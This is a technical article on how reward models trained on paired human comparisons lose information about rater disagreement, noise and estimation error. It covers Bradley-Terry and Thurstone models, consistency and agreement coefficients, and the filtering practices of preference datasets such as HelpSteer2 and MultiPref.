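# Recovering rater disagreement and uncertainty from paired comparisons for reward models

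## What a reward model learns from comparisons and what a single score leaves out

A reward model is a neural network that scores text, usually a language model's answers to prompts, so that answers people prefer get higher scores. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training the language models behind chatbots. People compare answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Because this last step uses the scores in place of human judgments, it misses anything about people's preferences that the scores leave out.

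*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains why developers collect comparisons. Qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer, and most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. One example in the survey comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. A person asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the person prefers the second answer. A reward model trains on the prompt, the two answers and which one won. This record doesn't include how much better the winner was or whether another person would have agreed.

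A rater is anyone who makes comparisons, and an item is anything they compare. The pair share p(i,j) is the fraction of raters who prefer item i to item j. A utility is a number for how much one rater values an item. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so only the relative sizes of gaps between utilities are meaningful.

### From votes to scores

Most reward models that output a score rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into the chance that one item beats the other:

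$$p(i,j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Here r is an item's score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, also write it as a ratio of positive strengths, π_i / (π_i + π_j), where the score is the logarithm of the strength. The ratio form makes it easy to see that odds multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then under the model A must beat C at 6 to 1, even if the raters' actual choices between A and C differ.

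To build the network, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in a layer that produces one number. They then train it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, gives the usual training loss, the quantity that training drives down:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

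The sum runs over n comparisons, each with a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss for a comparison is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to every answer's score doesn't change the loss. In statistical terms, Liu and colleagues write that comparisons identify only reward differences.

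Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer A to B, and the developer trains on all 100 votes. For that pair alone, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(70/30), or about 0.85, which corresponds to a predicted 70% preference for A. The model can therefore preserve the share of raters who prefer A, but not if the developer first reduces the votes to a majority label. As *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out, preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 then become the same hard label. When each pair has only one vote, which is common, the model can learn the share only by combining votes from similar pairs.

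*RRC* (2026), a paper on building rewards from rankings, divides mainstream reward models into discriminative ones, which output a score, and generative ones, which write a judgement in words. This section is about discriminative models, which use a Bradley-Terry formula.

### What "point estimate" means

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer a single best-fitting score. It applies a fixed curve to the gap between two answers' scores to get the probability that one is preferred to the other, so it does express some uncertainty. But each score is only a point estimate, which doesn't show how far raters differ over the answer or how precisely the data determine the score.

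The Bradley-Terry curve gives exactly the same winning chances as a model in which each answer's value in a comparison is its score plus random noise, and the higher value wins. The noise is drawn independently for each answer from the same extreme-value distribution (a particular lopsided bell curve), so it has the same spread for every answer, with a standard deviation of about 1.28 points. Training can move all the scores further apart, which makes the noise matter less overall, but it cannot make the noise larger for one answer than for another.

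That rules out some ordinary patterns. Suppose A is a plain answer, B is a divisive answer that half the raters love and half dislike, and C is a sloppy answer. Raters split evenly between A and B. Nine in ten prefer A to C, but only half prefer B to C, because the raters who dislike B prefer even the sloppy answer. A Bradley-Terry model that fits the even split between A and B must give them the same score, so it predicts the same result for both against C and can't reproduce all three shares.

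*RewardUQ* states the assumption that the reward is a deterministic function of the answer and all the randomness is in the final choice. Some researchers instead let each answer's reward vary around a mean, with its own spread. A larger spread flattens the logistic curve towards 50%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a more general model with a probability distribution over rewards, so Bradley-Terry is one choice of distribution among many, and a rather restrictive one. Even explicit allowances for human error tend to be uniform across pairs. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), for example, assumes the same 10% chance of a random answer for every pair.

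### Three reasons for a split vote

Ten raters compare two answers and split five to five. This could be disagreement, where five raters firmly prefer the first answer, five firmly prefer the second, and all of them would choose the same way if asked again next week. It could also be rater noise, where none of the ten has a real preference, each picks more or less at random because they have to choose, and about half would pick differently next week. Estimation error can accompany either one, since a five-to-five split among ten votes is compatible with a true pair share anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. Ten thousand raters would narrow that range to about one percentage point either side of the observed share, but wouldn't show whether the raters form two camps or are all indifferent.

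A Bradley-Terry model gives the two answers equal scores in all three cases, even though a developer should handle each case differently. If raters are split into two camps, the developer might want a language model that adapts to its user, or at least might not want the camp with one more rater to decide the matter. If everyone is indifferent, either answer will do. If there are too few votes, it makes sense to collect more.

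Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a better analysis of the same votes would not help. They describe each rater by an average leaning on a given pair, from −1 (always the second answer) to +1 (always the first), and define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance of that leaning across raters. In the two-camp case, the leanings are +1 and −1, so τ is 1. When all raters toss coins, every leaning is 0, so τ is 0. A third variable is how often a rater would have called a tie or declined to answer if the form had allowed it. Anonymous forced choices reveal only the average leaning across raters. If two situations have the same average, any test that tries to tell them apart using only such votes will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

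Asking the same rater twice distinguishes the two-camp case from the coin-tossing case. Two different raters disagree half the time in both, but a rater asked twice always gives the same answer in the first case and changes it half the time in the second. Saravanan and colleagues show that, in general, the rate at which different raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with themselves equals τ/2. Similarly, a "no preference" button reveals hidden ties. The paper supports the τ/2 result with proofs and simulated data, and the proofs assume that a rater's second answer is independent of the first, given that rater's leaning. A rater who remembers their first choice and repeats it for consistency will appear to have a firmer preference than they do.

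Machine-learning researchers more often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data would not remove. Estimation error is epistemic, while disagreement and rater noise are both aleatoric. A method can therefore separate the two kinds perfectly and still not distinguish raters who hold different preferences from raters who answer at random. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes this distinction. It treats disagreement that comes from mistakes or a badly designed task as noise, and disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs and experience as signal worth keeping.

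Split votes are common enough to matter. Pan, Yu and colleagues report in *FGD-Align* (2026) that raters disagree on 39% of the examples in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, two public preference datasets. They trace the splits to causes such as long-windedness, vague prompts and refusals to answer, which seem to be a mixture of noise and taste. The percentages don't show how much of the disagreement comes from each. In a corpus examined in *Whose Gold?* (2026), two experts judging the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time. The same paper notes that datasets with several raters per item rarely keep each rater's labels. PRISM assigns only one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item.

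### Why a group has no utility function of its own

Risk analysts met this problem well before language models existed, when they asked panels of experts or citizens to rank hazards and policies. The mathematician Roger Cooke has argued for decades that the usual goal, a utility function for the panel, is a mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if maximising expected utility, with a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. Cooke (2005), in *Stakeholder Preference Elicitation*, uses three composers to show why this theorem does not carry over to a group. In his example, a third of a population ranks Beethoven above Bach above Mozart, a third ranks Mozart above Beethoven above Bach, and a third ranks Bach above Mozart above Beethoven. Two thirds then prefer Beethoven to Bach, two thirds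 prefer Bach to Mozart, and two thirds prefer Mozart to Beethoven, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this population gives all three composers the same score and predicts 50% for each pair, although the true share is 67%. Three utility functions, each with a weight of one third, reproduce every share exactly. In *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, Neslo and Cooke (2011) propose estimating such a distribution over the members' utility functions, and they call the search for a single group function "a fool's errand". They add that evidence can bring people's probabilities together, but no comparable mechanism makes their utilities converge. Raters who look up the president of South Africa should end up agreeing on who it is, but they may still disagree about whether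 the advice to check a recent source was helpful or annoying.

Cooke also objects that Bradley-Terry treats a person's choices as random. Someone with utilities who prefers Bach to Mozart will choose Bach every time, so a formula that gives a 70% chance of choosing Bach does not describe that person. The formula makes more sense if 70% is the chance that a rater drawn at random from the population prefers Bach. But that reading treats each vote as coming from a newly drawn rater and ignores that one person made many of the comparisons.

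The argument shows that a group's majority preferences need not behave like one person's, but not that a group can never reach a decision. A developer training a single language model has to reach one, so a distribution of utilities postpones the question of how to combine them. Real raters also break the axioms. Neslo and Cooke accept this and reply that bad reasoning does not refute logic either. That is a fair defence of the axioms as an ideal, but an analyst still has a reason to check raters before modelling them.

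A more technical difficulty is that pair shares do not determine the distribution of rankings among raters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the types of rater behind them, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Suppose half the raters rank A above B above C and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair share is 50%, and B is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank B above A above C and the rest rank them in reverse, every pair share is still 50%, but B is the favourite of half the raters. Knowing which rater made each comparison helps a good deal, because a rater who compares all three pairs consistently has in effect supplied a ranking.

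### A short history

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, modelled a single observer whose impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next. He extended the model to groups on the condition that the group "is not split in some curious way", which rules out a group divided into two camps. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what became the Bradley-Terry model in 1928 as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice, while the economist Jacob Marschak was developing random utility models, in which a probability distribution over utility functions generates the choices. Cooke reviewed the paired-comparison models for risk analysts in a 1991 book, *Experts in Uncertainty*, and later worked with colleagues to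 recover distributions over utility functions from panels' answers. Neslo and Cooke interpreted Thurstone's bell curve as the spread of utilities across people, whereas Thurstone had started with variation within one person. Bradley-Terry entered machine learning through *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which fitted it to people's choices between short video clips of an agent's behaviour. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to text in 2019, and OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT in 2022, as other developers did for later chatbots.

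### The steps of the task

To recover the distribution of utilities behind a set of comparisons, an analyst first has to record which rater made each comparison and check whether the raters were choosing at random. The analyst then fits Thurstone or Bradley-Terry scores, with confidence intervals to show the estimation error. The next step is to test whether any population of consistent raters could have produced the observed shares. If one could, or nearly, probabilistic inversion reweights a large sample of simulated raters to find a distribution of utilities that reproduces those shares. The analyst then extends the distribution to items that nobody compared and tests its predictions on comparisons held back from the fitting. With language models, almost every answer is new, so a neural network has to produce the distribution, and the developer needs a way to tell real disagreement from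 a shortage of data. The last step is to decide which answer to prefer when the raters disagree.

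## Collecting comparisons and checking the raters

An analyst learns most by showing every rater every pair of items, but n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five items, 325 for 26 and 265,356 for 729. Neslo (2011), in *Discrete Decisions with Model Validation using Probabilistic Inversion*, faced the last two totals when planning studies of food products and health states. Neslo used shorter formats because earlier studies had found comparing all pairs a very heavy burden, and people who face hundreds of comparisons tend to become careless. Careless raters do more harm here than in most surveys because their carelessness is easy to mistake for disagreement.

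### Four formats

Ranking small groups of items takes raters less work than comparing every pair. Neslo puts the limit at about seven items at a time, and divided 17 health states into five groups of five. The last two states in each group were also the first two in the next, to catch raters who reverse themselves. Ranking five items gives answers for ten pairs, so a rater who ranked all the groups compared 46 of the 136 possible pairs, four of them twice.

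If only the extremes matter, raters can rank just the top and bottom items. Experts ranked the five safest and the five riskiest of the 26 food products. That settles 205 of the 325 pairs, because the top five beat everything below them and the bottom five lose to everything above them. Only the 120 pairs among the middle 16 products remain open. A single ranking can't contradict itself, so it can't be checked for consistency, but an analyst can still look for dominated items, those that another item matches or exceeds on every criterion. In a study of threats to coastal ecosystems that used this format, experts gave 22.4% of first places to dominated threats. Some of those were probably mistakes, but an expert who cared about something outside the study's five criteria would have voted the same way.

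Language-model developers usually collect one label per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, starts from a dataset with four labels per pair and keeps one at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". Collecting one label per pair covers the widest range of prompts for a given budget, which suits a network that has to generalise. But it is almost useless for checking raters, because each prompt usually has its own two answers and a rater rarely sees the same answer twice.

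| Format | One rater's work for 26 items | Pairs settled | Check on that rater | Test for a distribution of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 325 choices | 325 | Circular preferences | Yes, from the pair shares |
| Overlapping groups of five | 8 rankings | 73 | Reversals on 7 repeated pairs | Yes, by trying to fit one |
| Top five and bottom five | 10 items to rank | 205 | Dominated items, if there are any | Hard, as the middle items have no order |
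| One label per pair | 1 choice per pair shown | As many as shown | Usually none | No, as one vote is not a share |

An analyst can hold back some answers from any of these formats and try to predict them, but when each pair has only one label, each prediction is of a single vote.

It takes almost no effort to store an identifier for each rater and to give each rater enough comparisons for the identifier to be useful. *ResponseRank* samples whole raters because sampling single comparisons would have left some raters with only one. Randomising the order of the answers is just as easy. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a set of direct comparisons between the answers in HelpSteer2, that the second answer won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. They couldn't tell whether raters favoured the answer they had read last or whether stronger models had written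 more of the second answers.

### Why ties belong in the data

A "no preference" option separates indifference from a population split into two camps, as the previous section explained. Without it, indifferent raters can also look careless. Someone who has no preference among three items and picks at random will choose in a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) one time in four. A rater with several such trios can fail a consistency check without making a mistake.

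HelpSteer2-Preference, however, has no tie option, in order to discourage neutral ratings and make raters look harder at small differences. The paper gives some evidence for this choice. When two answers had received the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so a tie on a coarse scale often hides a preference. But averaging the labels created ties of a different kind. Three labels of −1, −1 and +1, where the sign shows which answer the rater preferred, average to −0.33, which rounds to zero, so a two-to-one split is recorded as a tie. HelpSteer2-Preference treated the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero as low-confidence data and left them out of training.

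*UNIBALANCE* (Cooke, 2008), a manual for a program that analyses paired comparisons, also recommends strict preferences, in this case because the standard rater statistics assume them. The program can still fit its models when there are ties. A sensible compromise is to allow ties, then ask raters who choose one which item they would pick if they had to. The analyst can use the forced answers for the statistics and the ties for interpretation.

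Ties also need care when computing pair shares. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) excludes them from one of its datasets. Under that rule, ten raters who give two votes to A, one to B and seven ties produce a pair share of 67%, the same as a hundred raters who split 67 to 33 with no ties. The number of ties should therefore be reported with the share.

### Consistency within one rater

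A circle of three preferences is called a circular triad, and no utility function can reproduce one. Let a_i be the number of items that item i beats in one rater's answers. The number of circular triads among n items is

$$CT = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{a_i}{2}$$

The first term counts every triad of items. In a triad that isn't circular, exactly one item beats the other two, so the sum counts the non-circular triads and the difference is the number of circular triads. Suppose a rater compares five items, and they win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times. There are 10 triads and the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 = 8, which leaves 2 circular triads.

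The coefficient of consistence, ζ, compares this with the largest number possible:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{24\,CT}{n^3 - n}\ \ (n \text{ odd}), \qquad \zeta = 1 - \frac{24\,CT}{n^3 - 4n}\ \ (n \text{ even})$$

It equals 1 when there are no circles and 0 when there are as many as possible. The rater above scores 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

A low count of circular triads among five items is weak evidence that a rater is more consistent than chance. Raters who tossed a coin for every pair would average 2.5 circular triads, and 47% of them would have two or fewer. Even a result with no circular triads would occur by chance 12% of the time, so no rater of five items can pass a test for better-than-chance consistency at the usual 5% level. With six items a rater can pass, but only with no circular triads.

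For more than seven items, Cooke gives an approximation by the statistician Maurice Kendall:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{8}{n-4}\left[\frac{1}{4}\binom{n}{3} - CT + \frac{1}{2}\right] + d, \qquad d = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{(n-4)^2}$$

If a rater tosses a coin for each comparison, this roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, so large values are evidence against coin-tossing. A coefficient of consistence means very little without the number of items compared. For example, a rater of ten items with 15 circular triads has ζ = 0.625, almost the same as the rater of five, but χ² is 40.7 with 20 degrees of freedom, a value that fewer than 1% of coin-tossers would reach.

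### Agreement between raters

For agreement across a panel, let E be the number of raters and a(i,j) the number who prefer item i to item j. The coefficient of agreement is

$$u = \frac{2\sum_{i \neq j}\binom{a(i,j)}{2}}{\binom{E}{2}\binom{n}{2}} - 1$$

The sum counts the times two raters make the same choice, and the denominator counts the times they could have. If A is the fraction of those times that they agree, u is 2A − 1. When ten raters split nine to one on a comparison, 36 of the 45 pairs of raters agree, so u is 0.6. When they split five to five, 20 of the 45 pairs agree, so u is −0.11.

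When raters rank items, Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, does a similar job. Add up the ranks that each item receives to get R_i, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Then

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{E^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Kendall's W is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if every item's ranks add up to the same total. In Neslo's five groups of health states, W ranged from 0.32 to 0.51, and a test rejected random ranking in every group. The test can reject random ranking even when agreement is weak. With 19 experts, a W of 0.32 implies an average rank correlation of only about 0.29 between pairs of experts.

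Neither coefficient measures whether each rater's own preferences are consistent. Cooke notes that u is 1 if everyone on a panel prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. W is 0 in that case, because each item wins once and so all three tie in rank.

Neither u nor W alone can distinguish two equal, opposing camps of raters from raters who choose at random, since both measures are near zero in either case. Adding ζ helps because members of opposing camps contradict each other but not themselves, so u is low and ζ is high for nearly everyone. When raters choose at random, both are low. If each rater compares enough items, an analyst can therefore separate disagreement from rater noise without asking anyone the same question twice. A rater who settles every close call by picking the shorter answer will also look consistent, though such a steady habit may count as a preference.

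### When to drop a rater

Cooke suggests considering dropping an expert when the test can't reject the hypothesis of random answers at about the 5% level. This requires raters to show that they aren't answering at random, and with five items it would make everyone on the panel a candidate for removal. Cooke also notes that many circular triads may mean that the items are hard to tell apart. If most of the panel gives circular preferences among the same three items, the problem is probably the items.

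Neslo kept only the experts who never reversed themselves on the four repeated pairs, which was 13 of 19. Someone answering at random has a one in 16 chance of passing, so the screen removes most such people, but it also removes many others. An expert who repeats their earlier answer nine times out of ten would pass only 66% of the time, which is close to the 68% who did pass. The six who failed may therefore have been just as careful as the thirteen who passed. Neslo fitted the utility model both with and without them, which is safer.

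This kind of check at least doesn't depend on what the rater prefers, so a person with unpopular but firm views passes as easily as anyone else. It can still remove some kinds of raters more than others, for instance those working in a second language, which is a reason to compare the pair shares before and after the check.

Removing raters because they disagree with others is much harder to defend if the aim is to measure disagreement. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) filtered out disagreement at several stages. The vendor removed annotations from raters who consistently had low agreement with others. From up to five labels per answer, the team kept the three that agreed most, then discarded about 10% of samples because the remaining labels were still too far apart. Altogether, the process removed about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted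 kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.791. On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and large gaps are penalised more than small ones. Clearer guidelines produced some of the rise. The team acknowledged that raters can differ because of individual preferences as well as misunderstandings, and chose a threshold that balanced noise against the amount of data left.

Keeping only the three most similar labels raises agreement however the raters choose their labels. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three must agree, so the rule would produce perfect agreement from random choices. It also turns a real three-to-two split into a unanimous vote. Finer scales reduce this effect but don't remove it. In HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.843 after this kind of filtering, and to 0.878 after the zeros were also removed.

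*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied similar filters on a larger scale. It collected three to five labels per pair from more than 6,400 people and reported a kappa of 0.89 over 40,476 pairs. It excluded samples with large remaining disagreement because the task might be "overly subjective". That is a reasonable choice for a developer who wants a clean training signal, and on factual questions a lone dissenter may have missed an error. But on questions of taste, the filter removes the disagreement an analyst wants to study. Even Pan and colleagues, who set out to preserve minority preferences, give zero weight to a label that lies far enough from the group's consensus.

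### How often raters disagree, and about what

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists four recent datasets with several labels per pair: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. Some raters in such data are models. In one dataset used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, the votes come from reward models trained towards different objectives.

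*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines human disagreement most closely. With help from the datasets' creators, Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including HelpSteer2 samples that the public version had left out because raters disagreed too much. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs with four labels each, two from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. Their version of HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Those raters scored each answer separately, so the preference is the difference between two scores.

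They called a pair diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. This definition gives the 39% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2 in the previous section. Although HelpSteer2 had a smaller share of diverging pairs, raters had strong preferences in both directions on 15% of its pairs, compared with 11% for MultiPref. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, far below the 0.89 for filtered data.

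Rates like these depend on how many people judge each pair. If 80% of the population prefers A, two raters will disagree 32% of the time, but at least two of four raters will disagree 59% of the time. Agreement between two raters is easier to compare across datasets. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. If preferences were divided equally strongly on every pair, 63% agreement would correspond to a split of roughly 75 to 25.

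Who the raters are may also matter. *Whose Gold?* compares MultiPref's experts with its crowdworkers on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Two raters per pool are too few to show that the pools themselves differ, because chance could produce this much disagreement. If both pools were drawn from a single population in which 80% of people preferred one of the two answers in each pair, they would choose opposite winners on about 11% of the pairs where both pools were unanimous.

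To find out what raters disagree about, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed the causes of disagreement. Three authors then used the list to label 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several labels. The table leaves out two kinds of dispute about refusals that account for 5% or less.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
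| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Errors and invented facts | 14% | 24% |
| Safety refusals | 16% | 0% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Another asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says there are none and the other lists some, so a disagreement between raters would be closer to a conflict of values.

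Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. The table makes that plausible, but the samples are so small that any of the larger percentages could be off by ten points, and the authors agreed only moderately on which causes applied (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). They also labelled only pairs on which raters disagreed, so the table doesn't show how often unanimous pairs contain one long answer and one short one.

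Some causes of disagreement are also more lasting than others. A clearer prompt might resolve a disagreement about what the user meant, and a fact-check might resolve one about an error, but preferences about length or pet discipline are more likely to persist. Even when two answers differ in length, a split between raters doesn't prove that they have different preferences about length, because a rater choosing at random could have contributed to it. Every label on a given pair in these datasets comes from a different rater, so we can't check whether a rater would make the same choice again. The written reasons that HelpSteer3 requires with each choice could help, since a rater who writes "too long" on one pair and picks the longer answer on the next five probably doesn't have a strong preference for shorter answers.

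## Fitting Thurstone and Bradley-Terry scores with confidence intervals

After checking the raters, an analyst has a table of pair shares, with 325 numbers for 26 items. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models both reduce these numbers to 26 scores. Each model treats whatever the scores can't explain as random noise, whether it came from lasting differences between raters or from one rater changing their mind. A confidence interval shows how much a score might have changed if the analyst had asked other raters from the same population. Readers can easily mistake this interval for a measure of how much raters disagree.

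### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

In Thurstone's model, a rater who compares items i and j draws a value for each one, X_i and X_j, from two normal distributions (bell curves) and picks the item with the higher value. Item i's values have mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, and ρ_ij is the correlation between the two draws. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, derive the law from the difference X_i − X_j. This difference is also normal, with mean μ_i − μ_j and variance

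$$\sigma_{ij}^2 = \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2\rho_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

Item i wins when the difference is above zero, so

$$p(i,j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sigma_{ij}}\right) \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \mu_i - \mu_j = \sigma_{ij}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(p(i,j)\big)$$

Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Its inverse converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 84% becomes about 1. The second equation is Thurstone's law. If 75% of raters prefer A to B, A's mean value is 0.67σ_AB above B's.

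Thurstone's law has too many unknowns to solve as it stands. Five items give ten pairs and therefore ten equations, but there are five means, five standard deviations and ten correlations to estimate. The analyst can choose the scale's zero and unit freely, which leaves 18 unknowns. Adding items doesn't help, because every new pair adds one equation and one correlation.

Thurstone therefore listed simplified cases, each with stronger assumptions than the last. (Case II, missing from the table, extends Case I from one observer to a group.)

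| Assumption | Unknowns for n items | Fewest items for a solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2n − 2 + n(n − 1)/2 | No number is enough |
| Same correlation for every pair (Case I) | 2n − 1 | 5 |
| No correlation (Case III) | 2n − 2 | 4 |
| No correlation, nearly equal variances (Case IV) | 2n − 2 | 4 |
| No correlation, equal variances (Case V) | n − 1 | 2 |

Case IV has as many unknowns as Case III, but its equations are much easier to solve. When σ_i and σ_j are close, σ_ij is approximately (σ_i + σ_j)/√2, and the law becomes linear in the unknowns:

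$$\mu_i - \mu_j = \frac{\sigma_i + \sigma_j}{\sqrt{2}}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(p(i,j)\big)$$

The approximation is only 2% off even when one standard deviation is 50% larger than the other. Thurstone expected this version to be the most useful. Cooke's program UNIBALANCE includes it as "Thurstone B" and allows any correlation that is the same for all pairs, since a shared correlation only changes the unit.

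Case V, which UNIBALANCE calls "Thurstone C", sets every σ_ij to 1, so the gap between two scores is Φ⁻¹(p(i,j)). Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling", but according to Tsukida and Gupta it became the most popular version.

Assuming equal variances, as Case V does, can distort the estimated distances between items. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone describes three handwriting specimens where 71% of judgments favour B over A and 71% favour C over B. Under Case V, the two gaps are equal. But if the spread of perceived excellence is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B, the second gap is 1.5 times the first. Thurstone's later paper, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, describes a criterion for deciding whether a dataset calls for unequal spreads.

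The assumption about correlation matters more when raters have different tastes. Suppose A and B are both long answers, and raters who like long answers value both highly, so the correlation between their values is 0.8. If 75% of raters prefer A to B, the gap between their means is 0.43 standard deviations of a single answer's value. An analyst who assumes no correlation would estimate 0.95. This wouldn't matter if every pair had a correlation of 0.8, but the values of two long answers are probably more correlated than those of a long answer and a short one.

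### Bradley-Terry from lifetimes and from Gumbel noise

The Bradley-Terry formula also follows from a story about random draws. Imagine two machine parts that fail at random, at constant rates λ_i and λ_j. The chance that a part is still working at time t is e^(−λt). Part i fails first if it fails at some time t while part j is still working, and adding up over all times gives

$$P(i \text{ fails first}) = \int_0^\infty \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t}\, e^{-\lambda_j t}\, dt = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

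This is Bradley-Terry with failure rates as the strengths. Cooke uses it for panels of experts who judge which of two components is more likely to fail, assuming that each expert imagines both components running and reports the one that fails first. The formula in the UNIBALANCE manual mistakenly has λ_j in the numerator. If part i fails twice as often as part j, it should fail first two times out of three, but the printed formula gives one in three. Fitting it would reverse the ranking of the parts. The printed fraction is the chance that part i lasts longer, and Hamilton and colleagues derive Bradley-Terry from a race that the longer-lived item wins. Their strengths are mean lifetimes, 1/λ, so their formula has i's own strength in the numerator, as the correct failure-rate formula does.

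Taking logarithms turns the lifetimes into scores with noise. Let T_i be the lifetime of part i and let X_i = −log T_i, so that the part that fails first has the highest X. Then

$$P(X_i \le x) = P(T_i \ge e^{-x}) = \exp(-\lambda_i e^{-x}) = \exp\big(-e^{-(x - r_i)}\big), \qquad r_i = \log\lambda_i$$

The last expression is a Gumbel distribution shifted by r_i, so each item's value is its score plus Gumbel noise. This distribution is a lopsided bell curve that underlies the Bradley-Terry model. Replacing λ with e^r in the lifetime formula gives σ(r_i − r_j), the logistic curve that reward models use.

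Hamilton and colleagues describe a psychological reason, dating from 1967, for choosing one kind of noise over the other. If a rater's impression of an item is the average of many small sensations, it will be roughly normal, which leads to Thurstone's model. If the strongest sensation decides, the impression will often follow a Gumbel distribution, which leads to Bradley-Terry. Raters might, for example, judge an essay by its average sentence and a joke by its best line. The two models' curves nearly coincide, so the share of votes each item wins in a pair would hardly ever show which way raters were judging.

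### Fitting more than two items

Either model fits the observed share exactly when there are two items, but with three or more, the score gaps usually don't add up. For example, the shares might put A 0.7 above B and B 0.7 above C, but A only 1.2 above C, which no three scores can reproduce. The traditional solution for Case V is least squares, which finds the scores with the smallest total squared error. If every pair has a share, item i's score is the average of Φ⁻¹(p(i,j)) over all n items, with its comparison against itself counted as zero.

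Plain least squares gives every share equal weight, although some shares determine the gap between two scores much more precisely than others. With 100 raters, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.13 when the share is 55% and 0.37 when it is 99%. Thurstone recommended weighting the equations for this reason. A unanimous share gives no finite estimate of the gap, because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite.

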